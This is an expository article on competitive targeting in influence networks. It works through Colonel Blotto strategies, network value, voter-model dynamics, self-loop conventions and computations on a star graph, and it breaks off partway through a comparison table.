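# Competitive targeting on influence networks: how mutual influence changes what each person in a contested audience is worth

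## The problem of competing for people who influence one another

Competitive targeting on influence networks is a problem in game theory and network economics. Several competitors with limited budgets try to win over the same people, and those people influence one another. The competitors may be firms with rival products, parties in an election or campaigns on opposite sides of a question. Winning one person therefore changes a competitor's chances with others, so the amount worth spending on a person depends partly on whom that person influences.

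Suppose two firms compete for five customers, each of whom will bring one unit of profit to the firm whose product they end up with. One customer, Ana, influences the other four. Each of the four first chooses the firm with the better offer, then has a one-in-four chance of copying Ana's choice instead. A firm that wins Ana gets one unit from her plus, on average, a quarter of a unit from each of the others, for a total of two. A firm that wins one of the others gets only three quarters of a unit on average, because that customer may copy Ana instead. So a firm that wins Ana and one other customer expects to finish with 2.75 customers, while a rival that wins the remaining three expects to finish with 2.25.

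Both firms can calculate this, so both want Ana, and neither knows what the other will offer her. A firm that spends its whole budget on Ana, who is worth two units, can lose the other four people, who are worth three units together.

A *competitor* is a player of the game, here a firm. An *individual* is one member of the contested audience, here a customer. Each competitor has a *budget*, the most it can spend, and splits it into *bids*, one for each individual. The full list of a competitor's bids is its *allocation*. The highest bid for an individual wins that individual's initial choice. An individual's *intrinsic value* is what they are worth to whoever holds them at the end, not counting their influence on others. It is one unit for each of the five individuals. An individual's *network value* is the total value their initial choice contributes on average, through that individual and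 everyone they influence. It is two units for Ana and 0.75 for each of the others.

### Why a fixed allocation loses

If people did not influence one another, competing for them would be a Colonel Blotto game. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) traces the model to Émile Borel's work of 1921. The colonel comes from a RAND memorandum, *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* (Gross and Wagner, 1950), in which he and an enemy divide their forces among several hills and the larger force takes each hill. For a marketer, the hills are customers and the forces are money.

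Suppose two competitors with $90 each bid on three prizes of equal value. If one bids $30 on each prize, a rival who expects this can bid nothing on the first and $45 on each of the others, winning two of the three. Dividing the money differently does not help the first competitor. If they bid $45, $45 and nothing, the rival can bid nothing, $60 and $30, and again win two. If they bid all $90 on one prize, the rival can split the money between the other two and win both.

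Masucci and Silva (2014) give the general strategy in *Strategic Resource Allocation for Competitive Influence in Social Networks*. The rival finds the least valuable prize that the fixed allocation funds, bids nothing there, and spreads the money saved over all the other prizes, winning every one of them. The argument needs finely divisible budgets, more than two prizes, and no prize worth half the total or more. If one prize is worth that much, the best plan is to put the whole budget on it. Ana, with two units out of five, is worth less than half. If her friends had copied her three times in eight instead of one in four, she would have been worth half, and the contest would have been over her alone.

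In game theory, a fixed allocation is a *pure strategy*. A *mixed strategy* draws the allocation at random from a stated distribution. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, describes it as a probability distribution over pure strategies. Paarporn and Marden give a practical reason to randomise, which is that anyone who can anticipate a fixed plan can exploit it. A rival who knows a competitor's mixed strategy knows only how likely each allocation is.

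Some ways of randomising still leave the competitor at a disadvantage, though. Suppose the competitor bids $45 on each of two prizes and nothing on the third, which it picks at random. A rival who knows this can bid $46 on one prize and $22 on each of the others. The $46 bid always wins, and each $22 bid wins when the competitor has bid nothing on that prize, which happens one time in three. The rival wins about 1.67 prizes on average, fewer than the two it would win against a fixed plan but still more than half of the three.

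Gross and Wagner closed this gap by constructing mixed strategies in which the bid on each prize is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $60, yet the three bids always add up to $90. Against such a strategy, a bid of $30 wins half the time and a bid of $45 wins three quarters of the time. Each dollar bid on a prize, up to $60, adds the same one-in-sixty chance of winning it, so a rival with $90 wins at most 1.5 prizes on average, however the money is divided.

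When both competitors play this way, they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own strategy. Because one side's gain in this game is the other's loss, the equilibrium strategy also guarantees at least half the prizes on average against any opponent with the same budget, however foolish or well informed. Nash's general proof that equilibria exist covers games with finitely many pure strategies, but a divisible budget allows infinitely many, so an explicit construction was useful for Blotto.

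### Customers who bring other customers

The distinction between intrinsic and network value comes from marketing research. Direct marketers traditionally sent a customer an offer if the expected profit from that customer exceeded the cost of the offer. In *Mining the Network Value of Customers* (2001), Domingos and Richardson called this expected profit the customer's intrinsic value. They added a network value, which is the profit from others whom the customer may influence to buy, from those whom they may influence in turn, and so on. A customer's total value is the sum of the two, so Ana would have an intrinsic value of one and a network value of one. Masucci and Silva, in *Advertising Competitions in Social Networks* (2016), use "network value" for the total, and the term has that meaning from here on.

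Domingos and Richardson drew two conclusions. A customer whose own purchases would not cover the cost of an offer may still be worth marketing to, because that customer can lead others to buy. And a profitable customer may not need an offer, because friends already make a purchase very likely.

They tested the idea on 2.8 million film ratings from EachMovie, a recommendation site. They linked each user to the five others with the most similar tastes, because they reasoned that a user's ratings reach strangers through the site's recommendations. They then compared ways of choosing whom to send an offer. A marketer who looks at customers one by one should never offer a free film, since every viewer who accepts is a loss, but the network method found people who were worth giving one to. When the offer was a discounted film, the one-by-one method picked customers who looked profitable on their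 own, and total profit fell. A few users were worth far more than everyone else.

A year later, Richardson and Domingos, in *Mining Knowledge-Sharing Sites for Viral Marketing*, studied Epinions, a product-review site where some 75,000 users listed the reviewers they trusted. The results show the first consequence unusually clearly. With a sale worth 1 and an offer costing 0.1, the expected profit without any marketing was 37.78. One-by-one marketing left it at 37.78 because no customer's own purchases justified the cost, so the marketer approached nobody. Marketing that counted influence raised it to 47.25, and letting the marketer choose how much to spend on each customer, instead of a plain yes or no, raised it to 51.14. When an offer cost 0.001, the yes-or-no figures were closer, at 66.08 without influence and 70.23 with it, because who influences whom matters less when almost everyone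 is worth an offer.

These profits come from a model, and nobody sent Epinions users any offers. Richardson and Domingos had no data on how users respond to marketing, so they assumed that an advertisement doubles a person's own probability of buying, and that every user gives equal weight to their own inclination and to the people they trust. In the earlier study, the correlation between predicted and actual film viewing was 0.18, though the model's only information about each film was its genre. The figures show that the two consequences can be large if influence works roughly as assumed, but they are much weaker evidence that influence does work that way.

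Richardson and Domingos add a third possibility, the customer who looks profitable but puts others off, for instance by giving nearly everything a poor rating. Their model cannot represent such a customer because it allows only positive influence.

The more useful difference between the two papers for a contest is in how they model a customer's network value. In the 2001 model, this value depends on who else has received an offer and who has already bought, so it is not a single number. The 2002 model makes each person's probability of buying a weighted average of their own inclination and their neighbours' probabilities. A customer's effect on the rest of the network is then the same whatever the marketer does elsewhere, and one calculation gives everybody's value. Finding the best plan for Epinions took 1.05 seconds, against an estimated 100 hours for the quickest of the earlier search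 methods (10 to 15 minutes with approximations). If values stay fixed in this way, a competitor can compute them first and consider the budget afterwards.

Both papers have one marketer and no rival. Zubcsek and Sarvary (2009), in *Direct Marketing on a Social Network*, put two firms on the same network. In their model, a message reaches its target and the target's direct contacts. A firm earns its full margin only on consumers its rival hasn't reached, because those reached by both can compare prices. When both firms know each consumer's position in the network, they both target the well-connected ones and can earn less than if they had sent their messages at random. High network value alone is therefore a poor guide to spending, because the rival has the same information about the network.

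### Three problems with similar names

Work on "competition" and "networks" covers at least three different problems, and a method for one of them does not solve the others.

One problem is choosing whom to recruit. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos's 2003 paper, *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, studied the version that most later work follows. A marketer can convince a limited number of people to adopt a product and wants the largest possible cascade of further adoptions, usually under a model in which adoption spreads by contagion. The solution is a list of people to convince, which contains only Ana if the marketer has one free sample to give away among the five customers. Zubcsek and Sarvary's firms face a competitive form of this problem, since they decide how many messages to send and to whom, at a set price per message.

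Another problem, and the one the two firms face over Ana and her friends, is choosing how much to spend on each person. Masucci and Silva noted in 2014 that most earlier studies took the cost of winning a customer as known. When a rival is bidding for the same customer, there is no fixed cost, because $40 wins Ana if the rival offers $39 and is wasted if the rival offers $41. Their model treats every customer as a Blotto battlefield and then lets opinions spread among the customers, and their 2016 paper extends it to several campaigns at once. By the Blotto argument, the amount spent on each customer will usually have to be random.

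In some Blotto contests, the network only determines which competitor can reach which prize. Erat (2024), in *Colonel Blotto Game*, imagines cheetahs that can hunt only in nearby grounds. An "accessibility network" links each cheetah to the gazelles within its range, and catching one gazelle does not make it easier to catch another. Similarly, firms might have overlapping sales territories and customers who never speak to one another. Each customer's network value would then equal their intrinsic value, however complex the network. Paarporn and Marden also survey games in which a defender must hold every point along at least one route through a network while an attacker tries to cut all the routes. The network sets the conditions for winning these games, but again no prize influences another.

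A paper treats one of the first two problems if its lines connect members of the audience and carry opinions between them, and Erat's problem if its lines connect competitors to prizes. Recruiting and spending differ in whether a competitor can secure a person at a known price.

### What an answer has to contain

Solving the spending problem starts with a network value for each person. A formula calculates this value from who listens to whom, how strongly, and how long opinions circulate before the competitors collect their payoffs. The results are easy to check when influence only moves customers between competitors and creates no new ones, because the network values must then add up to the same total as the intrinsic values. In the example, Ana's two units and her four friends' 0.75 each add up to five, which is also the total of their intrinsic values.

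The next step is an allocation for each competitor, usually a distribution of bids rather than a single list. We check it by holding the other competitors' strategies fixed and looking for any plan that would do better. Gross and Wagner's plan passes this check, but always bidding $45 on two of the three prizes fails because bids of $46, $22 and $22 beat it on average.

Both checks are internal, so an answer can pass them and still be wrong about the customers. Finding out whether Ana's friends copy her one time in four, and whether the better offer decides their first choice, requires records of who changed their mind and when. Ideally, these records would come from a campaign that made its offers at random, because friends often choose alike without either having persuaded the other.

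## Drawing the influence graph and setting the self-loops

To work out what each individual is worth, a competitor first needs to know who influences whom. An *influence graph* usually records this, with a node for each individual and an edge between any two who influence each other. Masucci and Silva use an undirected graph, whose edges have no arrows, and add *self-loops*, which are edges from a node to itself. They follow Even-Dar and Shapira, who used this set-up in *A Note on Maximizing the Spread of Influence in Social Networks* (2007) to choose recruits for a single marketer.

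Opinions spread over this graph by the *voter model*. At each step, every individual simultaneously picks one neighbour, uniformly at random, and adopts that neighbour's opinion, which here means siding with the same competitor. An individual with a self-loop counts as their own neighbour and can keep their opinion by picking themselves. In the 2016 version, which has several competitors, Masucci and Silva have each individual copy the neighbour's whole ranking of the competitors, so the same graph works for any number of competitors.

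The *influence matrix* M puts these chances in a table. Let N(i) be the set of individual i's neighbours, including i if there is a self-loop, and |N(i)| the number of people in it. Then

M(i,j) = 1/|N(i)| if j is in N(i), and 0 otherwise.

Row i of M lists the people i might copy and the chance of each. These chances sum to 1 because i always copies somebody. M is also used in the *DeGroot model*, in which opinions are numbers and each person's new opinion is an average of their neighbours' opinions, weighted by that person's row of M.

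### A hub and four leaves

Take five individuals, a hub and four leaves. Each leaf has an edge to the hub and none to the other leaves, and all five have a self-loop. The hub therefore has five neighbours, counting itself, and each leaf has two.

| | Hub | Leaf 1 | Leaf 2 | Leaf 3 | Leaf 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Leaf 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaf 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
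| Leaf 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Leaf 4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Two people joined by an undirected edge influence each other, but not necessarily equally. Everyone has the same total attention to divide among their neighbours, so the matrix can be asymmetrical even though the graph is symmetrical. A leaf copies the hub half the time, while the hub copies each leaf only one time in five. With a hundred leaves, each leaf would still copy the hub half the time, but the hub would copy each leaf only one time in 101.

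A person's row shows whom they listen to and their column shows who listens to them, so their worth to a competitor depends on the column. The two are easy to confuse, and papers differ on the layout. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) uses the one shown here. *Maximizing the Long-term Integral Influence in Social Networks Under the Voter Model* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) puts the influencer first and the listener second, which swaps rows and columns.

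### What a self-loop does

Self-loops let people keep their opinion by picking themselves, which a leaf does half the time. Without them, people could keep an opinion only by picking a neighbour who shared it, and a leaf would copy the hub at every step. The loops add inertia only from one step to the next, so a leaf that has picked itself for ten steps is as likely to copy the hub on the eleventh as it was on the first. Lasting attachment to an initial choice needs a different model.

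Self-loops also stop opinions from swinging back and forth forever. Suppose the star has no loops, firm A starts with the hub and firm B starts with the leaves. At the next step the hub copies a leaf and switches to B, while all four leaves copy the hub and switch to A. One step later they all switch back. Firm A has four customers after every odd step and one after every even step, so the value of winning the hub depends on whether the contest ends on an odd or even step. With loops, the hub has a 0.2 chance of siding with A after one step, and each leaf has a 0.5 chance. After three steps the chances are 0.368 and 0.395, and both eventually settle at 5/13, or about 0.385.

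Golub and Jackson give the general condition for opinions to settle in the DeGroot model. A cycle is a chain of influence that returns to its start. In a connected network, opinions settle from any starting point if and only if the cycle lengths have no common divisor above 1. In a star without self-loops, every cycle has an even number of steps, so opinions can fail to settle. A self-loop is a cycle of length one, so one self-loop anywhere in a connected network is enough. Some networks may not need one, because three mutual friends already form cycles of length two and three.

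The model therefore does not need a loop on everybody, and adding one assumes that everyone gives their own opinion some weight. Golub and Jackson mention people who defer completely to others because they begin without information or think others are better informed. The swinging also comes partly from the model's timing, since five people who updated one at a time could not all change at once. Even-Dar and Shapira report that, after simple changes, their results carry over to models without simultaneous updating. Loops used to stop the swinging should not be too weak. If all five people kept their opinion only one time in a hundred, the gap between the hub's chance and a leaf's would still be 82% of its original width after ten steps.

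A graph with self-loops and no other edges represents an audience whose members don't influence each other. Everyone copies only themselves, M is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and the contest is an ordinary Colonel Blotto game. This graph is a convenient test for any program that computes network values, because the program should return the intrinsic values. Masucci and Silva also consider the opposite extreme, in which everyone has an edge to everyone, themselves included. If the customers start out equally valuable, they remain so, and the best plan is the same as without influence. Among such customers, influence changes the contest only if some of them get more attention than others.

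### Counting a loop once or twice

A node's *degree* is the number of edges that meet at it, and a self-loop makes that count ambiguous. Graph theorists usually count a loop twice, because both its ends are at the same node. This keeps the sum of the degrees equal to twice the number of edges. But when a person with a self-loop picks a name at random from a list of their neighbours, their own name is on the list once, so the loop counts once.

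On the star, counting each loop once gives the hub a degree of 5 and each leaf a degree of 2, for a total of 13. Counting each loop twice gives 6 and 3, for a total of 18, which is twice the number of edges (four ties and five loops). Masucci and Silva's 2014 paper uses both counts. It defines degree as the number of neighbours, which counts each loop once, and M follows from that definition. But its star example has a hub of degree n + 1 and leaves of degree 3, which counts each loop twice.

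The mixture matters because the paper, like Even-Dar and Shapira, uses a long-run formula in which an individual's share of the influence is their degree divided by twice the number of edges. With each loop counted once toward degree, the hub's share on the star is 5/18 and each leaf's is 2/18. These shares add up to only 13/18, which leaves out more than a quarter of the audience's value.

A self-loop can count once or twice towards a person's degree. Either convention works if the modeller sticks to it, but the choice changes how often people pick themselves. On the star, counting loops twice makes the hub pick itself a third of the time instead of a fifth, and a leaf two thirds of the time instead of half. From here on a loop counts once, in keeping with M(i,j) = 1/|N(i)|, and a person's long-run share is their degree divided by the sum of the degrees, which is 13 on the star. Graph software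 may follow either convention, and the degree it reports for a lone node with one loop shows which.

### How firmly people hold their opinions

Both conventions make people with many ties less likely to keep their opinion than people with few, as *Dynamics and Inference for Voter Model Processes* (2022) notes. This follows from giving a person's own opinion a fixed weight alongside each friend's, however many friends they have, not from evidence about popular people.

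An alternative is to give everyone the same chance of keeping their opinion. *On a Voter Model with Context-Dependent Opinion Adoption* (2023) describes a "lazy" voter model, in which each individual tosses a coin, copies a random neighbour on heads and does nothing on tails. The coin may be biased, but the bias is the same for everyone. The rules compare as follows on the star, with a fair coin for the lazy model.

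| Rule for the self-loop | Chance that the hub picks itself | Chance that a leaf picks itself |
|---|---|---|
| Counts once | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| Counts twice | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Same chance for everyone | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The choice of rule can change a competitor's whole plan, because the hub's long-run value share is 5/13 under the first rule, 1/3 under the second and 1/2 under the third. Under the third rule, two equally funded competitors in a long contest would spend all their money on the hub, just as they would on Ana if she were worth half the total. Under the first two rules, they would have to spread their money and randomise how they divide it.

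Self-loops can also differ from person to person. In *Slower is faster* (2009), each voter has an inertia between 0 and 1, and a voter with an inertia of 0.9 switches only a tenth as often as an ordinary voter. This suits markets in which some customers have a contract to break and others don't, but it requires estimating an inertia for each customer. The same paper also lets inertia grow the longer a voter has held an opinion, which, surprisingly, can make the voters agree much sooner. A single matrix M can't describe this version because each voter's chance of switching depends on their history.

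### Arrows and unequal ties

An undirected graph can't represent Ana, from the opening example, because her four friends sometimes copied her and she never copied them. The hub of the star, by contrast, copies a leaf four times in five. A *directed* graph can represent Ana because its edges have arrows. Her row in the matrix has a 1 under her own name and zeros elsewhere, and each friend's row has 1/4 under Ana's name and 3/4 under the friend's own. A celebrity who has a million followers and listens to no one can be represented the same way. If the contest lasts ten steps instead of one, each friend ends up with Ana's initial choice 94% of the time.

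Manohara and Zehmakan (2025), in *Viral Marketing and Convergence Properties in Generalised Voter Model*, list the lack of directed and weighted edges among the voter model's basic shortcomings, and give one-way following on Instagram as an example. The reason to leave such edges out is mostly convenience. Golub and Jackson explain that an undirected graph with equal ties rules out one-way attention and listening to one friend more than another. But long-run influence on such a graph is proportional to degree, so it can be compared by counting each person's ties. Agreement also comes faster. Even-Dar and Shapira show that n people on an undirected graph with loops very probably all agree after on the order of n³ log n steps, whereas in Manohara and Zehmakan's general model, the number of steps before the process settles can grow exponentially with the size of the audience.

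The data often determine whether edges should be directed. A friendship that both people have confirmed is a reasonable undirected edge, while a list of followers gives directed ones. Zhou and colleagues treat an undirected edge as a pair of arrows, so they can apply one method to networks from both Facebook and Twitter. However, their weights do not suit a contest over a fixed audience. Someone with k sources gives each a weight of 1/(k + 1), and the remaining 1/(k + 1) goes to nobody, so part of the audience's value would disappear at every step.

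Ties can differ in strength without having arrows. Suppose the hub is married to one of the leaves, and their edge has strength 3 while every other edge and loop has strength 1. If people divide their attention in proportion to strength, the hub copies its spouse three times in seven and each other leaf one time in seven, and the spouse copies the hub three times in four. Even-Dar and Shapira state that their results extend to weighted graphs, and a loop that counts twice is a loop with strength 2. Equal ties need only a list of who knows whom. Weighted ties are more realistic where good data on strength exist, but measuring strength introduces errors.

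All these versions keep the ties fixed while the contest runs, which Golub and Jackson acknowledge is rigid. In *A Network Formation Game for Katz Centrality Maximization*, Balaji R, Wankhede and Tallapragada (2026) study people who choose the strength of their own ties to gain influence.

### Audiences in separate pieces

An influence graph can be disconnected. Suppose two more customers join the star's audience, each with a self-loop and a tie to the other but none to the original five. Opinions can't pass between the two groups, so each settles on its own consensus, possibly in favour of different competitors. The hub can't influence the pair, so their value adds nothing to what the hub is worth. The rule that long-run influence is proportional to degree then holds only within each group. Applying it to all seven people at once would give the pair 4/17 of the total value, but two of seven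 equally valuable customers are worth 2/7. Each competitor still has one budget for both groups, so money spent on the pair is not available for the star.

A customer with no ties to anyone is a group of one and must have a self-loop for M to be defined. Without it, the customer would have no neighbours and 1/|N(i)| would divide by zero.

In a directed graph, a group can influence outsiders without being influenced by them. Golub and Jackson call a group *closed* if its members listen to nobody outside it. Ana listens to nobody, so she is a closed group by herself. People outside every closed group lose all their influence in the long run, and their opinions come to depend entirely on the closed groups. Suppose Ana's friends also listen to Ben, who listens to nobody either, and each friend copies Ana one time in four and Ben one time in eight. In the long run, a friend will hold Ana's initial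 choice two thirds of the time and Ben's one third of the time. If the contest lasts long enough, any money a competitor spends on the friends themselves is wasted.

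## Computing each individual's network value

Suppose a contest on the star lasts three steps and leaf 1 ends it as a customer of firm A. We can trace that opinion back to its origin if we know that leaf 1 copied the hub at the third step, the hub copied leaf 3 at the second, and leaf 3 copied itself at the first. Leaf 1 is then A's customer because A won leaf 3's initial choice. Everybody copies exactly one person at each step, so every final opinion has exactly one origin.

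The trail from leaf 1 to the hub to leaf 3 is a *random walk*, a path that moves at each step from one person to a randomly picked neighbour. Even-Dar and Shapira use random walks to solve the voter model. The chance that individual i holds j's initial opinion after t steps equals the chance that a t-step random walk starting at i ends at j. *Interacting Particle Systems on Random Graphs* (2024) illustrates the same idea with eight people in a ring, each starting with a different opinion.

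Multiplying the influence matrix by itself gives these chances. Over two steps, leaf 1 can acquire the hub's initial opinion in two ways. It can copy the hub at the second step after the hub picks itself at the first (1/2 × 1/5 = 0.1), or it can pick itself at the second step after copying the hub at the first (1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25). The total, 0.35, is the entry for leaf 1 and the hub in M². Similarly, the chances after t steps are the entries of Mᵗ. The chances can be multiplied because nobody's pick depends on earlier picks.

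### From copying chances to values

Let q(j) be the chance that a competitor wins individual j's initial choice, and let t be the target time, the number of steps after which the competitors collect their payoffs. Individual i then sides with the competitor at the end with a chance of Σⱼ Mᵗ(i,j) q(j). Multiplying by i's intrinsic value w(i) and adding up over the audience gives the competitor's expected payoff:

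Σᵢ w(i) Σⱼ Mᵗ(i,j) q(j).

This sum groups the payoff by the people who hold the opinions at the end. Grouping it by the people with whom the opinions began turns it into Σⱼ v(j) q(j), where

v(j) = Σᵢ w(i) Mᵗ(i,j).

This v(j) is j's network value. Masucci and Silva (2016) give the formula and note that the payoff has the same form as in a contest without influence, with v in place of w. Once a competitor has computed the values, it can ignore the graph and bid for each person as a separate prize.

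The formula doesn't depend on how competitors win people at the start. In *Defensive Resource Allocation in Social Networks* (Masucci and Silva, 2015), each firm's chance of winning a customer equals its share of the total spending on that customer, instead of the higher bid winning outright. This changes q but not v. The correlation between people's final opinions doesn't affect the formula either, because an expected total depends only on each person's own chances.

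Network values can be computed without a table of Mᵗ. Everyone starts with their intrinsic value. In each round, they pass everything they hold to the people they might copy, themselves included, in the proportions given by their row of M. After t rounds, each person holds their network value. In the opening example, each of the four friends passes a quarter of a unit to Ana and keeps the rest, so after one round Ana has two units and each friend has 0.75. Value travels from listener to source, in the opposite direction to opinions. For an audience the size of Epinions (75,000 users), Mᵗ has more than five billion entries, while a round of passing takes one multiplication per tie in each direction.

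Each person passes on exactly the value they hold, because every row of M sums to 1. The network values therefore add up to the same total as the intrinsic values at every target time.

The same weights apply in the DeGroot model. An opinion of 1 means complete support for firm A, and 0 means complete support for firm B. Under Golub and Jackson's updating rule, i's opinion after t steps is Σⱼ Mᵗ(i,j) x(j), where x(j) is j's initial opinion. Weighting everyone's final opinion by their intrinsic value and adding the results gives Σⱼ v(j) x(j). This total is exact in the DeGroot model but only an average over many possible contests in the voter model. The DeGroot version suits a firm whose revenue from each customer rises with that customer's support, but not one whose customers buy everything from the firm they prefer.

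### The star, step by step

Suppose all five people on the star have an intrinsic value of 1. In the first round, the hub gives 0.2 to each person, including itself, and each leaf gives 0.5 to the hub and keeps 0.5. The hub now holds 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.2, and each leaf holds 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. In the second round, the hub gives each person, including itself, a fifth of its 2.2, and each leaf gives the hub half of its 0.7. The hub then holds 0.44 + 4 × 0.35 = 1.84, and each leaf holds 0.44 + 0.35 = 0.79.

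The table also covers an audience in which the hub will never buy anything and each leaf is worth 1.25, so the total is again 5.

| Target time | Hub, if all are worth 1 | Each leaf, if all are worth 1 | Hub, if worth 0 itself | Each leaf, if worth 1.25 itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 0.79 | 1.75 | 0.8125 |
| 3 | 1.948 | 0.763 | 1.975 | 0.756 |
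| Long run | 25/13 (about 1.92) | 10/13 (about 0.77) | 25/13 | 10/13 |

In a one-step contest, the hub that buys nothing is worth 2.5, half the total, which makes it the only person worth bidding for against one equally funded rival. It is worth more than the hub that buys because all the intrinsic value starts with the leaves, which pass half of it to the hub. The buying hub starts with a unit of its own and immediately gives most of it away. With a target time of two, the non-buying hub falls to 35% of the total and a competitor should spread its money again, so an error of one step in the target time can change the whole plan.

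On this star, the values overshoot their long-run levels. Each step moves the hub's value to the other side of its long-run level, at 30% of the previous distance. After four steps, the values in the equal-value case are within half a percent of their long-run levels.

Without self-loops, the values keep overshooting, just as opinions on the star never settled. After an odd number of steps, the hub is worth 4 and each leaf 0.25, so a competitor would bid only for the hub. After an even number, all five people are worth 1 again, and a competitor would treat them alike.

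If every loop has weight L and every tie has weight 1, the hub's long-run share of the value is

(4 + L) / (8 + 5L).

Here 4 + L is the total weight of the hub's ties and loop, and 8 + 5L is the sum of these totals over all five people. Setting L to 1 or 2 gives the earlier shares of 5/13 and 1/3. As L grows, the share falls towards 1/5, the hub's share when nobody influences anyone. As L shrinks towards zero, the share rises towards 1/2, midway between the two values that alternate on the loopless star. If L is the same for everybody, a competitor that knows the ties but not how firmly people hold their opinions can therefore put the hub's long-run share between 20% and 50%.

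Some competitors, such as subscription services, collect money at every step. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of the field, mentions work on recruiting people to maximise the total from start to end. Each person's value under such a payoff is the sum of their values for each payment date. On the equal-value star, with payments after each of the first three steps, the hub is worth 2.2 + 1.84 + 1.948 = 5.988 out of 15, or about 2 per payment.

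### What is left in the long run

On any connected undirected graph with self-loops, long-run value shares are proportional to degree. Suppose everyone on the star starts with one unit for each neighbour, counting themselves, so the hub has five units and each leaf has two. In the next round, everyone keeps one unit and passes one to each other neighbour. The hub again ends up with five units and each leaf with two, so nobody's holding changes. The self-loops guarantee that values settle at these proportions from any starting point.

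The starting distribution of intrinsic value therefore stops mattering, so both halves of the table end in the same row. The 2015 model lets the firms value each customer differently. Firm A might assign intrinsic value only to the hub, and firm B only to the leaves. After one step, A would value all five people equally, while B would put half its total on the hub. If the target time were distant enough, they would agree on each person's share, though their totals might still differ.

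How long the values take to approach their long-run levels depends on the graph. Suppose there are two groups of 50 people, everyone knows everyone else in their own group, and a single friendship links the groups. If all the intrinsic value starts in one group, half of it eventually moves to the other, but less than 4% has moved after 100 steps. Even-Dar and Shapira use the long-run values for target times of at least n⁵ steps, where n is the number of people. This cautious bound covers the worst graphs, and they note that much shorter times are enough on graphs where random walks spread out quickly. The bound is 3,125 steps for the star, which needed about four, and more than 10²⁴ steps for 75,000 people. For a campaign with a target date, computing the values for that date is safer than assuming they have reached their long-run levels.

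Over a short period, degree can be a poor guide to network value. Suppose everyone has an intrinsic value of 1, and one person has ten friends, each of whom has 50 neighbours counting themselves. After one step, this person is worth about 0.29, because each friend copies them only one time in fifty. The hub of the star has fewer friends but is worth 2.2. If both belonged to the same connected audience, the person with ten friends would be worth more in the long run, in the ratio 11 to 5. *Opinion Dynamics* credits Even-Dar and Shapira with showing that picking the people of highest degree is optimal. Their result applies when the target time is long and everyone costs the same to recruit.

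On a *regular* graph, everybody has the same number of neighbours, k, and so receives 1/k of what each neighbour holds. If they all start with the same intrinsic value, they keep it at every target time. Passing value between neighbours evens out any initial differences, in a single step if everyone knows everyone.

In a directed graph, counting ties doesn't measure influence correctly, even in the long run. Under Golub and Jackson's general rule, each person's influence is the sum of their listeners' influence, weighted by the attention each listener pays them. In one of their examples, person 1 listens equally to persons 2 and 3, person 2 listens only to person 1, and person 3 listens only to person 2. Person 2 has two listeners and person 1 has one, yet each has 2/5 of the long-run influence, because person 1's only listener is influential and listens to no one else.

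### Two errors in the 2014 paper

Theorem 2 of Masucci and Silva's 2014 paper gives a different formula, in which individual i's share of the total value is the sum of row i of Mᵗ. The correct share, when everyone has the same intrinsic value, is the sum of column i divided by n. Since every row sums to 1, the printed formula makes everyone equally valuable on every network at every target time. It also makes the shares add up to n instead of 1, so a competitor who followed it would bid an average of its whole budget on each individual.

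The mistake is in the paper's expression for the chance that v sides with a competitor. It uses random walks from u to v, but by the paper's own earlier proposition they should run from v to u. Even-Dar and Shapira's 2007 paper makes the same reversal in a lemma, just after stating the direction correctly. Taken literally, their score for choosing recruits over a short period would be the same for everybody. Neither error affects the long-run results, which depend on the limiting shares. Masucci and Silva's 2015 and 2016 papers have the right order.

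A program with the same reversal can pass several sensible tests. When intrinsic values are equal, the row sums add up to n, as the correct values do, and each row sum is correct if nobody influences anyone else or if the graph is regular. The error shows up in the equal-value star, where the hub should be worth 2.2 after one step but its row sums to 1. It also shows up with unequal intrinsic values. If the hub starts at 0 and each leaf at 1.25, the reversed calculation gives the hub 1 and each leaf 0.625, for a total of 3.5 instead of 5.

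The other error is that the paper counts self-loops twice in the star example, which gives the hub of an n-person star a degree of n + 1 and each leaf a degree of 3. The hub's share then approaches 1/4 as the star grows. Counting loops once, as M does, gives degrees of n and 2, so the hub's share is n/(3n − 2), which approaches 1/3. The paper uses this star to measure how much influence changes the best bids, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1, and reports 1/4 for a large star. The correct value is 1/3, so influence changes the best bids somewhat more in this example than the paper reports.

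### A share of the value or a chance of everything

A competitor that wins the hub and one leaf of the star has a long-run share of 7/13, or an expected 2.69 of the five customers. But the voter model on a connected graph with self-loops ends in consensus, so the competitor finishes with all five customers about 54% of the time and with none about 46% of the time.

This follows from the random walks. If two people's trails back through time reach the same person at the same step, they follow the same path from then on, so both opinions have the same origin. *Dynamical noise sensitivity for the voter model* (2021) notes that any two such walks on a finite connected graph eventually meet. In a long enough contest, all the trails therefore merge, and everyone's opinion goes back to one member of the original audience. A person's long-run value share is the chance that they are that member. *Random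 walks and diffusion on networks* (2016) notes that an opinion's chance of winning everybody is the sum of these chances for the people who start with it.

This works for any number of competitors. Gauy, Abramishvili and colleagues (2025), in *Voter Model Meets Rumour Spreading*, give an example with four people. The first three all know one another, and the fourth knows only the third. With no self-loops, their degrees are 2, 2, 3 and 1. If blue starts with the first person, red with the third and orange with the other two, the chances that blue, red and orange win everyone are 2/8, 3/8 and 3/8 respectively.

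Gauy and colleagues then let the second and fourth people start without an opinion and adopt the first one they hear about. Red's chance rises to 5/8, because the fourth person can only hear about red and the second is equally likely to hear about red or blue. If the two had instead started with a choice made by coin toss, as customers with equal offers do in Masucci and Silva's 2014 model, red's chance would have been 9/16. When people can start undecided, a competitor's gain from winning someone depends on who around them is still undecided, so the formula for v no longer fully measures that gain.

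The formula also depends on who starts each exchange of opinions. *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* (Sood, Antal and Redner, 2007) compares three rules under which one person changes opinion at a time. Its results give the following long-run shares on the star without loops.

| What happens at each step | Hub's share | Each leaf's share |
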